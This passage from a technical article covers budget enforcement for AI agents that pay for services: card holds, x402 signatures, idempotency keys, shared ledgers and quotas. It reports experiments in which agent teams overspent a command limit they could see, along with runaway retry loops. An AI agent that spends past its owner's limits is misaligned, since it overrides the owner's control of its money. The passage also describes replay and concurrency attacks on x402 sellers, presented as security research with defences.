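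The rate limit for checking signatures was far higher than the limit for settling payments. Each request passed the check, the seller did the work, and the facilitator then rejected most of the settlements as too frequent. The researchers note that official hosted services, including Coinbase's, may have enough capacity to keep the problem from appearing, but anyone who deploys the standard template gets the low limit.

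The proposed remedy is to reserve settlement capacity before starting the work, just as a hold reserves money. With capacity for 10 settlements per second, the facilitator would accept 10 of the 50 requests and immediately refuse the other 40. The refused buyers would have to wait or go elsewhere, but the seller wouldn't work for free.

A seller could instead queue the payments and retry them. At 10 per second, the 50 payments would settle in five seconds, well within the 65 seconds that a signature stays valid. But if 50 requests keep arriving every second, the queue grows by 40 per second, and a request that arrives after t seconds waits about 4t seconds for settlement. Signatures that arrive after roughly 16 seconds would therefore expire before settlement. Batching raises the limit much further, since the x402 Foundation's sample code for payment channels puts up to 100 claims in one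 transaction.

Settlement may also never start. Ling and colleagues found that x402's official adapter for Flask, a Python web framework, settles a payment only if the server's reply has a status code in the 200s. Redirects use codes in the 300s, so a buyer who is redirected to a file stored elsewhere gets it without paying. The other eight official adapters they examined settle in this case. An honest buyer's ledger should still keep the hold until the signature expires, because the seller may notice the missing payment and submit it.

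Deliveries that the seller can't take back need an earlier cut-off. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* requires the seller's system to stop issuing tickets or confirming orders some time before the buyer can reclaim the money from escrow. The margin is

M = submission time + inclusion time + time to finality + clock difference

The seller needs a longer margin than the buyer does in the release rule, because its transaction must first reach the blockchain. The protocol's example allows 60 seconds for submission, 120 for inclusion and 30 for clock differences, or under five minutes in total. If the escrow expires at 18:00, a travel seller should issue no tickets after 17:55. If a payment still arrives too late, the contract rejects it and the buyer can reclaim the money despite having the ticket. Under the protocol, the operator, which submits the payment, must then compensate the seller.

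### Jobs that outlast their hold

Increasing a hold doesn't always extend it. Visa's increments raise the amount but not the time limit, so for a 45-night stay, a hotel has to charge for the nights so far within 30 days and request a new authorization for the rest. On Mastercard, each increment starts a new 30-day period. In Revolut's example, an increment on day 15 moves the merchant's deadline from day 29 to day 44, and another on day 35 moves it to day 64.

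Revolut's Visa guidance contradicts itself. It says any increment shortens the period to four days, but its hotel example keeps the original 29-day deadline after two increments. Revolut tells merchants to follow the deadline it returns for each order.

Renewing a hold can require twice the money. Suppose an agent with a $100 budget has a $60 hold for a job that is running late. The seller asks for another $60 hold before the first expires, but only $40 is available, so the ledger keeper refuses. If the software frees the first hold too early, the seller may charge against both holds.

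The hotel's method avoids this if the seller can charge for part of the work. If the job has used 35 dollars of a 60-dollar hold, the seller charges 35 and the other 25 return to the budget. The agent can then open a new 25-dollar hold for the rest of the job, and its total commitment is still 60.

A job that produces a single result at the end is harder to split. With an escrow contract, the operator can void the old hold before the buyer signs a new one, but the seller has no money reserved in between and may want to pause the work. With single-use x402 signatures, the buyer could sign a replacement with the same nonce and a later deadline. Only one of the two signatures could settle, so the ledger would need to count only one 60-dollar hold until the later deadline. Developers would have to add this themselves and check that the facilitator accepts a reused nonce, since Circle, for example,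 requires a new one for every payment.

Channels without a fixed expiry need no renewal. But each top-up during a long job should still pass the owner's budget check, because a job that runs longer than expected may also cost more.

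## Repeated requests and double reservations

A double reservation is two holds for one intended purchase. On cards, the usual cause is a lost message or a coding mistake, and the card networks charge fees that discourage merchants from repeating failed requests. An agent can repeat a purchase every few seconds, and its language model may produce different wording for the same purchase each time. The changed wording can defeat the key that normally prevents duplicates by marking a request as a repeat.

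### How one card purchase gets two holds

An agent orders a $40 item. The issuer approves the merchant's request and holds $40, but its reply gets lost. The merchant's system stops waiting and sends a new request. If nothing marks this as a repeat, the issuer treats it as a second purchase and holds another $40.

The lost reply also makes the first hold harder to cancel. Visa creates a transaction identifier for each estimated authorization and returns it in the reply. According to Visa, the merchant must include that identifier in every later increment, reversal and final charge. Without the reply, the merchant doesn't have the identifier, but it does have its own trace number for the purchase, which should be the same in the original request and the reversal.

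A changed order can also lead to a second hold. If the agent adds a 5-dollar item to a 40-dollar order, the merchant can raise the existing hold by 5 dollars or request a new authorization for 45. The new authorization leaves 85 dollars on hold until the merchant reverses the original 40. Visa presents estimated and incremental authorizations partly as a way to avoid replacing one hold with another.

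A missing reversal has the same effect if the agent cancels the order and buys the item elsewhere. The first shop's 40-dollar hold remains alongside the second shop's until the issuer releases it.

Finally, one purchase counts twice, as both a charge and a hold, if the issuer can't match the two. Under Visa's rules, a merchant that doesn't mark an estimate as one, or sends the wrong transaction identifier with an increment, may be liable if the issuer disputes the payment.

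### Held twice, charged twice or delivered twice

A repeated request can have three different results, and each needs its own remedy.

| Result for one 40-dollar order | Who loses | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The issuer holds 80 dollars, and the merchant charges 40 | The buyer, who can't use the other 40 for a while | A reversal |
| The merchant charges 40 dollars twice | The buyer, who pays 80 | A refund |
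| The merchant charges 40 dollars once but delivers twice | The seller | A check before the second delivery |

The spending cap limits the buyer's loss in the first two cases, since both holds count against the cap. It doesn't help the seller in the third case, because the buyer's ledger correctly shows one purchase and one payment.

### What networks charge for retries

To discourage merchants from retrying declined payments, card networks charge for excessive attempts. Visa's rules once allowed four retries in 16 days, but merchants made far more, according to a notice on the website of the Mexican bank Banorte. Visa therefore raised the limit to 15 retries in 30 days and introduced a fee for each one after that. In May 2025 it raised the limit again, to 20, because issuers were approving more payments after the fifteenth retry, according to PayPal's *April 2025 Release Guide* (2025). Visa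 also began to keep separate counts for payments started by cardholders and those started by merchants.

Each excess Visa retry costs 10 cents within a country and 25 cents across borders, according to PayPal's *How to avoid excessive retries penalties*. The cross-border fee was 15 cents in several regions until April 2026, according to Checkout.com's *Changes to Visa system integrity fees* (2026). Checkout.com's *When can I retry a declined transaction?* gives Mastercard's limits as 10 retries in 24 hours and 35 in 30 days. Mastercard charges 30 to 55 cents for each excess attempt, according to IXOPAY's *Mastercard TPE Excessive Authorizations Fee*. Banks set their own prices when they pass these fees on. In Canada, TD (2026) lists 15 Canadian cents for domestic Visa payments and 74 for Mastercard.

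Merchants should never retry some declined payments. Visa charges a fee for any retry after a decline code indicating that the issuer will never approve the payment, for example because the account is closed. Mastercard has similar codes, and its fee applies even if the merchant changes the amount before trying again.

These limits do little to prevent double reservations because they apply to declined requests, and a duplicate hold comes from an approved request. According to PayPal, Mastercard's 35-attempt threshold in the EU applies to declined attempts on the same card, at the same merchant and for the same amount. An agent that tries a different merchant or a slightly different amount starts a new count. Visa's US misuse fee covers approved holds that never lead to a charge, but it applies only after the hold has tied up the buyer's money.

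The merchant, not the agent, pays the fees for excess retries. If an agent resubmitted a declined order every two seconds, it would use up Visa's 20 free retries in 40 seconds. After a day, the merchant would owe about $4,300 at 10 cents per retry. A merchant would presumably block the agent long before that, but the agent's owner shouldn't rely on every merchant to notice.

### Agents stuck in loops

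Repetition seems to be a common way for agents to waste money. *Token Budgets* catalogues 110 budget overruns from public bug trackers, and the largest group, with 27 entries from 12 software frameworks, is retry loops. The next largest, with 22, is costs that users couldn't see properly.

In one retry loop, an agent built with the LangGraph framework kept trying again after an error. *Token Budgets* recreated this case with a 2-cent budget and compared tools for stopping the loop. Three limited the number of steps, and two added up the cost after each call. All five exceeded the budget in all 30 runs, while a tool that reserved money before each call never did. The runs were almost identical, so they amount to roughly one observation per tool, but the reason for the result is clear. Limiting the number of steps doesn't limit what each step costs, and a check after a call comes too late to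 stop that call.

In a more expensive case, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, got stuck in a loop while compacting its own conversation to save space, and one user spent 235 dollars in four days. The developers fixed the problem within two days of the report, but users filed at least ten more reports of the same pattern between August and December 2025. The case shows how repetition can increase spending, but it isn't clearly a retry loop because the agent was repeating an internal step rather than a failed request.

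The catalogue can't show how common retry loops are. Its search terms included "infinite loop" and "runaway", which would favour reports of them. Only 63 of the 110 entries are confirmed incidents, and the rest are mostly feature requests or gaps that developers acknowledged. Two people who sorted the entries by cause agreed only moderately, scoring 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. In one entry, for example, the software ignored a user's limit on retries, which could count as a retry loop or as a setting that didn't work. *Token Budgets* therefore doesn't base its claims on the size of each group.

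A second search covered 20 projects chosen by popularity instead of by cost-related words. It turned up the main groups again, although only one person classified the results. Both searches covered bills for running agents rather than holds, so they support the claim that agents repeat themselves at their owners' expense but don't measure how often agents reserve money twice.

### How much money repeated holds tie up

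The amount that repeated requests tie up depends on three quantities:

- λ is the number of holds the agent opens per second.
- τ is the time each hold stays open, in seconds.
- h is the size of each hold.

At any moment, the open holds are those from the last τ seconds. The agent opened λ × τ holds in that time, so once the first holds begin to expire, the total tied up is

K = λ × τ × h

An agent that retries every two seconds opens half a hold per second. If each hold is for 50 cents and stays open for ten minutes, then

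K = 0.5 × 600 × $0.50 = $150

All 300 open holds may be for one 50-cent purchase. The agent would reach a 100-dollar cap after 200 holds, in less than seven minutes. The ledger keeper would then reject every other purchase until a hold expired, and the loop would probably take the freed money first because it sends a request every two seconds.

A merchant that retries once a day opens far fewer holds.

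| Time between 50-cent requests | Each hold stays open for | Open holds | Money tied up |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 10 minutes | At most 1 | At most $0.50 |
| One day | 10 days | 10 | $5 |
| Two seconds | 65 seconds | About 32 | About $16 |
| Two seconds | 10 minutes | 300 | $150 |
| Two seconds | 10 days | 432,000 | $216,000 without a cap |

Long card holds are tolerable partly because merchants retry slowly. With ten-day holds, daily retries tie up 5 dollars, but an agent retrying at machine speed would exhaust any ordinary budget almost immediately. A system for agents therefore needs shorter holds, slower retries or a way to recognise repeated requests.

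Slowing the retries down is the easiest of these. If the agent's software waits two seconds before the first retry and doubles the wait each time, it makes nine requests in the first ten minutes, including the original. That ties up 4.50 dollars instead of 150, but the agent can still buy the same thing twice.

### How an idempotency key stops a repeat

An idempotency key is an identifier that lets the receiver recognise repeats of a request and carry it out only once. For a 50-cent hold it works like this:

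1. The agent's software creates a random key and saves it before sending anything.
2. It sends the request for the hold with the key attached.
3. The ledger keeper looks for the key among those it has saved. The key is new, so the ledger keeper records it as in progress and opens the hold.
4. It saves its reply next to the key and sends the reply, which gets lost.
5. The software stops waiting and sends the same request with the same key.
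6. The ledger keeper finds the key and returns the saved reply without opening another hold.

The ledger keeper has to look up and record the key in one indivisible step, as with the budget check. If a copy of the request arrives while the first is still in progress, the ledger keeper can tell the sender to wait.

A key should also work for only one set of details. If the software reuses the key but now asks for 80 cents, the ledger keeper should return an error. If it returned the old reply, the agent might start an 80-cent job with only 50 cents on hold.

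The ledger keeper must store each key for as long as a repeated request might arrive. If it deletes keys after 24 hours, a later retry opens a second hold.

### When the model writes the request again

Idempotency keys work well for ordinary software, which stores a request and resends it unchanged. With an agent, the model may retry the request instead. A payment tool that creates a new key each time the model calls it can still safely resend a request within one call. But if the tool reports a timeout and the model calls it again, the second call gets a new key and places a second hold.

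Calculating the key from the text of the request helps only if the text stays the same. A model may write "tomorrow's weather in Oslo" on its first attempt and "the Oslo forecast for 6 December" on its second, which gives the two requests different keys even though they have the same purpose.

The model may also plan the purchase again from scratch if the agent restarts, or if its software shortens a long conversation and drops the record of the first attempt. The new plan may use a different seller, whose server has no record of the old key.

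Letting the model choose the key isn't reliable either. It may generate a new key for a repeated request, which creates a second hold, or reuse an old key for a different purchase. If both purchases have the same price and seller, the ledger keeper may not detect the reuse. It then returns the old reply, and the agent never gets the second item.

### One key for each intended purchase

A better method is to keep a list of intended purchases outside the model and give each entry its own key. An entry might allow one Oslo forecast for 6 December at up to 50 cents. The model can write the request and suggest a seller, but the payment software takes the key from the list. The ledger keeper allows only one hold or charge for that entry, even if the model sends another request with different wording.

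The list has to cover all sellers, or the agent might buy the same forecast from each one. If the first seller doesn't reply, the software has to apply the previous section's release rule before trying another. If the signature is long-lived, the agent may have to wait more than a day, unless the owner accepts the risk of paying twice.

The model must not be able to add entries, because it may list the Oslo forecast again under another description and get a second key. The owner can approve the list at the start, or a fixed rule can create one entry for each step of an approved plan. The software also has to match each step to its entry, since asking the model to do so would bring back the original problem.

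This method may block a second purchase that the owner wants. An owner may need two seats on the same flight, or two answers from the same model to compare. The list can include a quantity of two, with a separate key for each unit. If nobody foresaw the need, the agent has to ask for permission.

The rule should be stricter for more expensive purchases. Asking the owner about a second 50-cent forecast may take more time than the forecast is worth, but a second 400-dollar flight clearly justifies asking. For cheap purchases, the ledger keeper could allow up to three holds per entry. The loop that tied up 150 dollars would then tie up at most 1.50 dollars, and the agent could still make an occasional second purchase without asking.

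### One payment and two deliveries

In x402, the nonce in a signed payment works as a kind of idempotency key. If the agent's first request times out, its software can resend the same signed payment, and the blockchain will accept the nonce only once. If the software signs a new payment with a new nonce, both payments may go through. For fixed-price purchases, resending the original payment is therefore safer for the buyer.

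The nonce prevents a second payment, but it doesn't stop the seller from doing the work twice. Ling and colleagues tested this with Coinbase's facilitator on the Base blockchain, with their own shop as the seller. In each of 50 rounds, they sent the shop 20 simultaneous requests with the same signed payment. In three rounds (6 percent), the shop delivered twice but was paid only once. The two replies contained different random data, so the server had produced two separate results.

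Several copies of the request can pass verification before the blockchain records the nonce as used. The contract then accepts one payment and rejects the rest, but the server has already delivered the results.

The test was not a very effective way to steal cheap services. The researchers sent 1,000 requests and got three free results, worth about 3 cents in total at the median x402 price. With only 50 rounds, the true rate of free results per round could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 17 percent. The problem could still be costly for a seller of expensive work. Ling and colleagues also cite an incident outside the tests, in which a developer reported that four out of five simultaneous requests received the same proof of payment.

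Sellers can't detect this from the blockchain alone. Ling and colleagues found no duplicate nonces there, as expected if the contract accepts each nonce only once. Sellers have to compare the number of results they delivered with the number of payments they received.

### Marking a payment as pending

To prevent duplicate deliveries, Ling and colleagues propose that the facilitator mark each nonce as pending before the seller starts work. The check works as follows:

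1. A signed payment arrives, and the facilitator looks up its nonce.
2. If the nonce is new, the facilitator marks it as pending in the same indivisible step and lets the request through.
3. If another request arrives with that nonce, the facilitator rejects it.
4. When the blockchain confirms the payment, the facilitator changes the mark from pending to used.

Only one of 20 simultaneous copies of a request now reaches the seller. In the researchers' tests, a set of defences against this and other attacks stopped all 500 attempts.

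But rejecting repeats can hurt an honest buyer. If the seller's reply gets lost, the buyer has paid but received nothing, and its retry fails because the nonce is already pending or used. The seller should therefore save the result and return it when the same buyer repeats the same request, as the ledger keeper does with an idempotency key. The facilitator also needs a rule for payments that never go through, and it shouldn't clear a pending mark just because its own timeout has passed.

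x402 already has a partial version of this check for payments on the Solana blockchain. Developers added a cache in March 2026 that remembers payments for 120 seconds. It keeps them only in memory, so a restart can erase the record, and a second server may not see it at all. A shared database would avoid both problems.

One operator handles payments for 195 of the 263 active x402 merchants on Base. Ling and colleagues see this as a risk because a fault at that operator could affect most of these merchants. The operator could also protect most of them by adding the check.

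### Reusing one signature

A retry that is safe under the x402 specification may cause a second charge under thirdweb's version of "upto". Thirdweb lets a seller settle several times under one signature, so sending that signature again can start and pay for another job. Ling and colleagues tested this with a 1-dollar signature for a service costing 1 cent per call. The signature could pay for up to 99 calls beyond the one the buyer intended, and the reuse worked in all ten trials.

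Someone who intercepts the signature, for example through a compromised proxy server, can make those extra calls at the buyer's expense. An agent that keeps resending its own request can accidentally do the same. The buyer can't lose more than the 1 dollar it signed for. The researchers found only 39 services from eight merchants that offered "upto" payments, so few buyers currently face this risk.

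A single-use signature can also pay for the wrong item, because an x402 signature for a fixed-price purchase doesn't include which item the buyer is paying for. In all 100 rounds of a test, Ling and colleagues signed a payment for one item and used it to get another item at the same price from the same seller. When they combined this with simultaneous requests, the seller delivered the wrong item in 48 percent of trials and both items for one payment in 6 percent. Of the websites they examined, 38 percent offered several items at the same price.

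The proposed remedy is to include a fingerprint of the full request in the signature, so that the signature works only for that request. This protects the seller from a buyer who pays for one item and takes another. It doesn't stop an agent from buying the same thing twice, because a reworded request has a different fingerprint and the agent's software will sign a new payment for it. The owner still needs the list of intended purchases to prevent duplicates.

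## Many simultaneous requests against one budget

An agent can exceed its cap even when every purchase is different, useful and small enough to fit by itself. This happens when several requests arrive before the ledger keeper has recorded the first, so it checks them all against the same old balance. The keys that stop repeated purchases don't help, because none of these requests is a repeat.

### Two purchases of 6 from a budget of 10

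*Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026), a paper on why teams of AI agents fail, gives an example in which two agents share an unspent budget of 10. Each wants to spend 6, sees that 6 is less than 10, and goes ahead, so together they spend 12. Each agent's check was correct given the information it had, but neither could see the other's purchase.

Heng states this as a proposition. If at least two agents share a budget B of at least 1, two of them can each make a purchase that is valid against the same starting balance, even though the two purchases together exceed B. One case is enough to prove it. If both agents spend the whole budget, each purchase is valid on its own, but the total is 2B. With m agents, the total can reach m × B.

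Database researchers call operations "invariant-confluent" if separate computers can carry them out without coordinating and the combined result still satisfies a given rule, such as that a balance can't fall below zero. Adding money to a budget meets this definition, since two top-ups can never push the balance below zero. Spending doesn't, so the agents must either coordinate or divide the budget beforehand.

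Two agents that exchange messages can still overspend a shared budget. Each can ask the other "have you spent anything?", truthfully answer no, and then spend 6. The exchange protects the budget only if one agent waits until the other has finished, which is already a form of coordination.

### Agents that could see the balance still overspent

Heng tested whether it helps to show agents the shared total. The task came from TeamBench, a set of problems for teams of agents, and allowed a team of three to run 20 commands between them. Heng ran each version five times, using the same language model throughout.

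| How the team shared the limit | Runs over the limit | Commands attempted or run |
|---|---|---|
| No shared count | 5 of 5 | 57 to 72 run |
| Every agent could see the live count | 4 of 5 | Median of 29 run |
| Software refused the 21st command | 0 of 5 | 20 run, 1 to 32 more refused |
| Fixed quotas of 14 and 6 for two of the agents | 0 of 5 | At most 20 run |

The live count reduced the overspending but didn't stop it. The agents seem to have carried on past a limit they could see. An out-of-date count probably wasn't the main cause, because if three agents each run one command at a time and all read a count of 19, they end at 22, not 29. The experiment is therefore better evidence that software must enforce a limit than that simultaneous requests are common.

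In an earlier round of the same study, the software enforced a limit on the wrong count, and teams ran 22 to 67 commands against a limit of 20. An owner who wants to cap dollars has the same problem if the ledger counts only calls.

### How slow accounting leads to overspending

Even a ledger keeper that enforces the right limit can approve too much if its total is out of date. The size of the error depends on three quantities:

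- λ is the largest number of purchases per second.
- d is the delay, in seconds, before a purchase appears in the total.
- a is the amount of each purchase.

Consider the last purchase the ledger keeper approves. It approves that purchase because the recorded total is at most L − a, where L is the cap. The recorded total leaves out everything from the previous d seconds, which is at most λ × d purchases. Adding those and the last purchase gives a true total of at most

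(L − a) + λ × d × a + a = L + λ × d × a

The overspend is therefore at most λ × d × a, or request rate times delay times amount.

Stripe's *Issuing spending controls*, its guide to limits on cards that businesses issue, mentions a delay of up to 30 seconds before a purchase counts towards the spending total. The delay is harmless for a person who buys something once a minute, because each purchase counts before the next one. An agent that makes ten 20-cent purchases per second can make 300 purchases, totaling 60 dollars, before the first one counts.

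| Spending limit | Agent reaches the limit after | Approvals stop after | Total spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 5 seconds | 35 seconds | $70 |
| $100 | 50 seconds | 80 seconds | $160 |
| $500 | 250 seconds | 280 seconds | $560 |

The overspend is 60 dollars in every row, which is 12% of a 500-dollar limit but six times a 10-dollar limit. Stripe describes its totals as best-effort, so 30 seconds isn't a guaranteed maximum.

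The agent may be stopped sooner, because Stripe checks that the business has enough money in the balance that funds its cards before it applies spending limits. According to Stripe's *Issued card authorizations*, the amount of each hold leaves that balance once the purchase is approved. If the balance contains only 100 dollars, the agent should stop near 100 instead of 160. But if the business funds several cards from that balance, the agent would use up the money for all of them.

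Stripe can also ask the owner's software to approve each purchase. That software can keep an up-to-date ledger and decline the 501st 20-cent purchase under a 100-dollar cap. Stripe's default limits wouldn't help in this example. The 10,000-dollar limit per purchase is far above 20 cents, and the 500-dollar daily limit relies on the same delayed total.

An owner who can't get a more up-to-date spending total can set the limit below the cap by the largest possible overspend. Here that overspend is 60 dollars, so a 100-dollar cap needs a 40-dollar limit. For a 10-dollar cap, no limit is low enough at this purchase rate, and the owner has to slow the agent down. At one purchase every two seconds, the overspend is at most 3 dollars, so a 7-dollar limit would keep spending within the cap.

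Agents often send requests in bursts, which makes an average rate misleading. If an agent starts 50 jobs at once, a tenth of a second's delay in updating the balance is long enough for all 50 to pass the budget check. If each job costs 20 cents, the agent spends $10 against the same outdated balance.

### Three sub-agents that overspend their owner's budget

*Token Budgets* includes an experiment with this kind of burst. In each run, three sub-agents called Claude Haiku 4.5 at the same time, sharing a budget of 60 units. A unit was a thousandth of a cent. The software estimated each call at 31 units, and the actual cost was 23.

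In the version without a lock, each sub-agent checked that its estimate fit within the budget, called the model, and recorded the cost when the answer came back. The program ran only one piece of code at a time, but it switched to another sub-agent whenever it was waiting for the model. All three sub-agents therefore checked the budget before any had recorded a cost.

The locked version checked the budget and reserved the estimate in one step. The first sub-agent reserved 31 units, which left 29, and the software refused the other two. Another version gave each sub-agent its own third of the budget.

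| Version | Budget | Sub-agents that ran | Units spent | Runs over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared budget, cost recorded afterwards | 60 | 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Shared budget, estimate reserved first | 60 | 1 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Separate quotas | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Separate quotas | 100 | 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

The researcher had turned off the model's randomness, so the 30 runs of each version were almost identical. They show how the overspend happens, but not how often. Once all three calls go ahead, the overspend follows from arithmetic (3 × 23 = 69). The researcher wrote the faulty program for the test, modelling it on a pattern that accounts for 11 of the catalogue's 110 entries.

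Testing can easily miss a fault like this. The version without a lock stays within a budget of 69 or 100 units and fails only when somebody lowers the budget or adds sub-agents, even though the code hasn't changed.

The owner bears the loss here. The model provider delivers three answers and bills for all three, so the owner pays 69 units against a budget of 60.

### Fifty requests that the seller pays for

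By contrast, when Ling and colleagues sent 50 simultaneous requests to a thirdweb deployment that sold AI output, all 50 passed the allowance check. The requests drew on one signed allowance of 1 cent, under thirdweb's version of "upto", which lets a seller charge several times against one signature. They all passed because the check read the allowance without reserving any of it.

The seller answered all 50 requests, delivering output worth about 4.7 cents. It collected payment for four of them, about 0.1 cents in total, and the blockchain rejected the other 46 charges. By value, 97.76 percent of the output went unpaid.

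Here the seller lost the money. The buyer's ceiling worked as intended, since the buyer paid far less than the 1 cent it had signed for. The researchers present this as an attack, but an honest agent could cause the same loss by splitting a job into 50 parallel requests.

The 1-cent allowance explains most but not all of the loss. Even if the seller had collected the full cent, about 79 percent of the output's value would have gone unpaid. Ling and colleagues attribute all 46 rejections to the exhausted allowance, yet nearly 0.9 cents remained after the four payments. The unpaid answers cost about 0.1 cents each on average, so the allowance should have covered several more. Something else must have blocked those payments, possibly the limit on settlements per second that caused losses in another test of the same deployment.

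### One ledger that checks and reserves in a single step

The most direct remedy is the locked version from *Token Budgets*, in which a single ledger subtracts each hold before checking the next request. The lock should cover only the check and the reservation, not the work that follows. If each reservation takes a thousandth of a second, the last of 50 simultaneous requests waits about a twentieth of a second. If the software also kept the lock during each two-second model call, the last request would wait more than a minute and a half.

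*Token Budgets* measured this bookkeeping at less than 200 nanoseconds per operation inside a single program. When agents run on different machines, every purchase needs a message to the ledger and a reply, which might add 50 milliseconds. If the ledger is unreachable, the agents have to stop buying.

A version number can replace the lock. Each agent reads the balance and its version, and the ledger keeper accepts a hold only if the version hasn't changed since. Heng proves that this gives the same result as if the agents had taken turns, as long as the check and the update happen in one step. But if 50 agents read the same version, one succeeds and 49 have to try again. If they all keep retrying together, they need 1,275 attempts to make 50 purchases.

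The ledger also leaves money unused because each hold is usually larger than the bill. In the locked experiment, the single call cost 23 units and left 37, enough for another 31-unit hold. A second sub-agent could have run if it had waited and asked again. An agent's software should therefore treat a refusal as temporary while other holds are open.

### Dividing the money into quotas

The second remedy is to give each agent its own share of the budget. If the shares add up to B and no agent exceeds its share, the total can't exceed B, no matter when the requests arrive. Each agent can check its own share without contacting anyone.

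The idea comes from the escrow method, a database technique of the 1980s that lets simultaneous transactions each reserve part of a shared quantity, much as card holds do. Later systems used it to divide the quantity among several computers. *Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems (Extended Version)* (2014) gives the example of a bank that splits a 100-dollar balance among five servers. Each server can pay out 20 dollars without contacting the others, and they need to communicate only when one requires more.

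*Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants* (2015) describes the shares as rights to spend. A counter that stands at 40 and must not fall below 10 has 30 rights, which three servers might hold in shares of ten. Subtracting 5 uses five rights, and adding 5 creates five. A server without enough rights must refuse the operation or obtain rights from another server.

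The main drawback of quotas is less flexibility. If five agents have 20 dollars each, none of them can make a 30-dollar purchase, even when the whole 100 dollars is unspent. In the 60-unit test with quotas, no sub-agent could run because each had 20 units and needed a 31-unit hold. When the same 60 units were in one shared ledger, a sub-agent could run.

Unequal shares can reduce the problem. *Agent Contracts* (2026), a framework for limiting what agents consume, proposes dividing a budget by the estimated difficulty of each agent's work and keeping 10 to 15 percent in reserve. With a 100-dollar budget, a 10-dollar reserve and three tasks of difficulty 1, 2 and 3, the agents get 15, 30 and 45 dollars. If the first agent finishes after spending 9 dollars, its remaining 6 go to the reserve, raising it to 16.

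The reserve is also a shared budget. If two agents each request 10 of those 16 dollars and the software checks both requests before recording either, it hands out 20 dollars. Transfers from the reserve therefore need the single-step ledger too, even though agents draw on the reserve less often.

The size of each share determines how often the agents use it. If ten agents together make ten 20-cent purchases per second, they spend $2 per second.

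| Money each agent takes at a time | Requests to the central ledger | Most that can sit idle with the agents |
|---|---|---|
| None, every purchase goes to the ledger | 10 per second | $0 |
| $1 | 2 per second | $10 |
| $5 | 1 every 2.5 seconds | $50 |

When an agent gives part of its budget to a sub-agent, the system must subtract that part from the agent's own budget. *Concordat* does this when a parent agent passes work to a child, and it doesn't allow the child an unlimited budget if the parent's is limited. *Token Budgets* uses the Rust compiler to enforce a similar rule. A program that gives the same budget to two sub-agents doesn't compile, but this protection works only within one program.

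Agents that lose contact with each other need quotas to keep spending safely. Suppose 1 dollar remains and two agents can't communicate. The first agent can't tell whether the second has already spent the dollar, so any rule that lets it spend when the dollar is available also lets it spend when the dollar is gone. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* uses this kind of argument to prove that disconnected agents can safely keep spending only money assigned exclusively to them beforehand.

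Taking back the share of an agent that has gone silent carries the same risk as freeing a hold after a timeout, because the agent's last payment may still go through. In the paper's example, two workers, each permitted one payment, make three in total, even though the shares always added up correctly.

Quotas also need fast accounting. If the owner in the Stripe example gives each of ten agents a card with a 10-dollar limit, and each agent makes one 20-cent purchase per second, each can overspend by 6 dollars during the 30-second delay. Together they can still exceed their combined 100-dollar limit by 60 dollars.

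### A deposit for each session

To guarantee that a seller gets paid, Ling and colleagues propose reserve-commit, in which the facilitator moves the maximum price into escrow before the work starts and the contract refunds the unused part afterwards. Neither a ledger on the buyer's side nor a set of quotas provides this guarantee.

If each of the 50 requests had a maximum of 0.2 cents, the buyer's 1 cent would cover five deposits. The contract would reject the other 45 requests before the seller did any work on them. The seller would answer fewer requests but could collect payment for each one.

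A separate deposit for each request would add a blockchain transaction and a wait of about a second to an answer worth a tenth of a cent. The researchers therefore suggest a payment channel to spread this overhead over a session, so that 50 requests need one initial wait instead of 50.

The seller then has to track the deposit itself, subtracting the maximum price of every request in progress. A 50-cent deposit with a maximum of 10 cents per request supports five requests at once, even if each ends up costing 4 cents. If the seller checks a 1-cent deposit 50 times without reserving anything, it can give away work, as the thirdweb seller did. If the buyer pays with vouchers that state a running total, the latest voucher must cover all the requests in progress.

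The thirdweb seller could have done part of this without a deposit. All 50 requests used a signature made out to that seller, so its server could have subtracted each request's maximum from the allowance and refused any that exceeded what was left. But the buyer could still have spent the wallet's money elsewhere before the seller charged for the work, a risk that only a deposit removes.

A deposit is in effect a quota reserved for one seller, and an agent that wants to switch sellers must wait for a refund. The owner also needs a ledger to count the deposits. Sub-agents sharing a wallet can't together deposit more than it contains, because the blockchain processes transfers in order, but they can exceed their task's budget if the wallet contains more than that.

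| Remedy | Protects | Delay | Idle money | Lost flexibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ledger that reserves in a single step | The payer | One message and reply per purchase between machines | The unused part of each open hold | Agents can't buy while the ledger is unreachable |
| Separate quotas | The payer | None until an agent needs more | Every unspent share | An agent can't use another's share without a transfer |
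| Escrowed deposit per session | The seller, and the payer if a ledger limits total deposits | One blockchain transaction before the session starts | The unused deposit until the refund | The money can go to only one seller |

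## A hold-based spending permission for an agent, step by step

An owner can enforce a hard cap by putting a payment program between the agent and its money. Only this program has the card numbers, wallet keys and passwords needed to pay, and it opens a hold before releasing any payment. Every charge therefore passes through a hold, which is one of the four conditions of the earlier proof. The other three become rules about when the program may change its ledger.

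### Four states and four operations

A hold is open while the seller may still charge it, settled once the final charge has arrived, and released once it is certain that no charge can follow. It is marked as unknown if the program cannot determine the outcome of the purchase, for example because the seller never replied. An unknown hold can still become settled or released when evidence arrives, but settled and released holds never change.

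In the pseudocode, L is the limit, P is the total of charges, and H is the total of open and unknown holds. "In one step" means no other request can read or change the ledger while the step runs.

```
reserve(key, seller, max, deadline):
    in one step:
        if key exists with the same details: return its hold
        if key exists with other details: refuse
        if max <= 0 or max > L - P - H: refuse
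        H = H + max
        save a new hold (key, seller, max, deadline, open)
        return the new hold
```

The operation takes the key of the intended purchase, the seller, the largest possible charge and the seller's deadline for charging. If the agent repeats a purchase, the operation returns the existing hold and the program resends the payment it already signed. For a card, the largest possible charge has to include any amount the merchant may add to the hold.

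```
extend(hold, number, extra):
    in one step:
        if number was used before: return the earlier answer
        if hold is not open: refuse
        if extra <= 0 or extra > L - P - H: refuse
        hold.max = hold.max + extra
        H = H + extra
        save number and the answer
```

Each request to extend a hold needs its own number. Without one, a request for $2 more that was sent twice would add $4. The program rejects requests to extend an unknown hold because the job may no longer be running.

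```
settle(hold, charge):
    in one step:
        if hold is settled or released: refuse
        if charge < 0 or charge > hold.max: refuse
        H = H - hold.max
        P = P + charge
        hold becomes settled
```

A contract can enforce these refusals, but a card charge may reach the account anyway. The program then has to add the charge to P and stop buying if the total exceeds L.

```
release(hold, evidence):
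    in one step:
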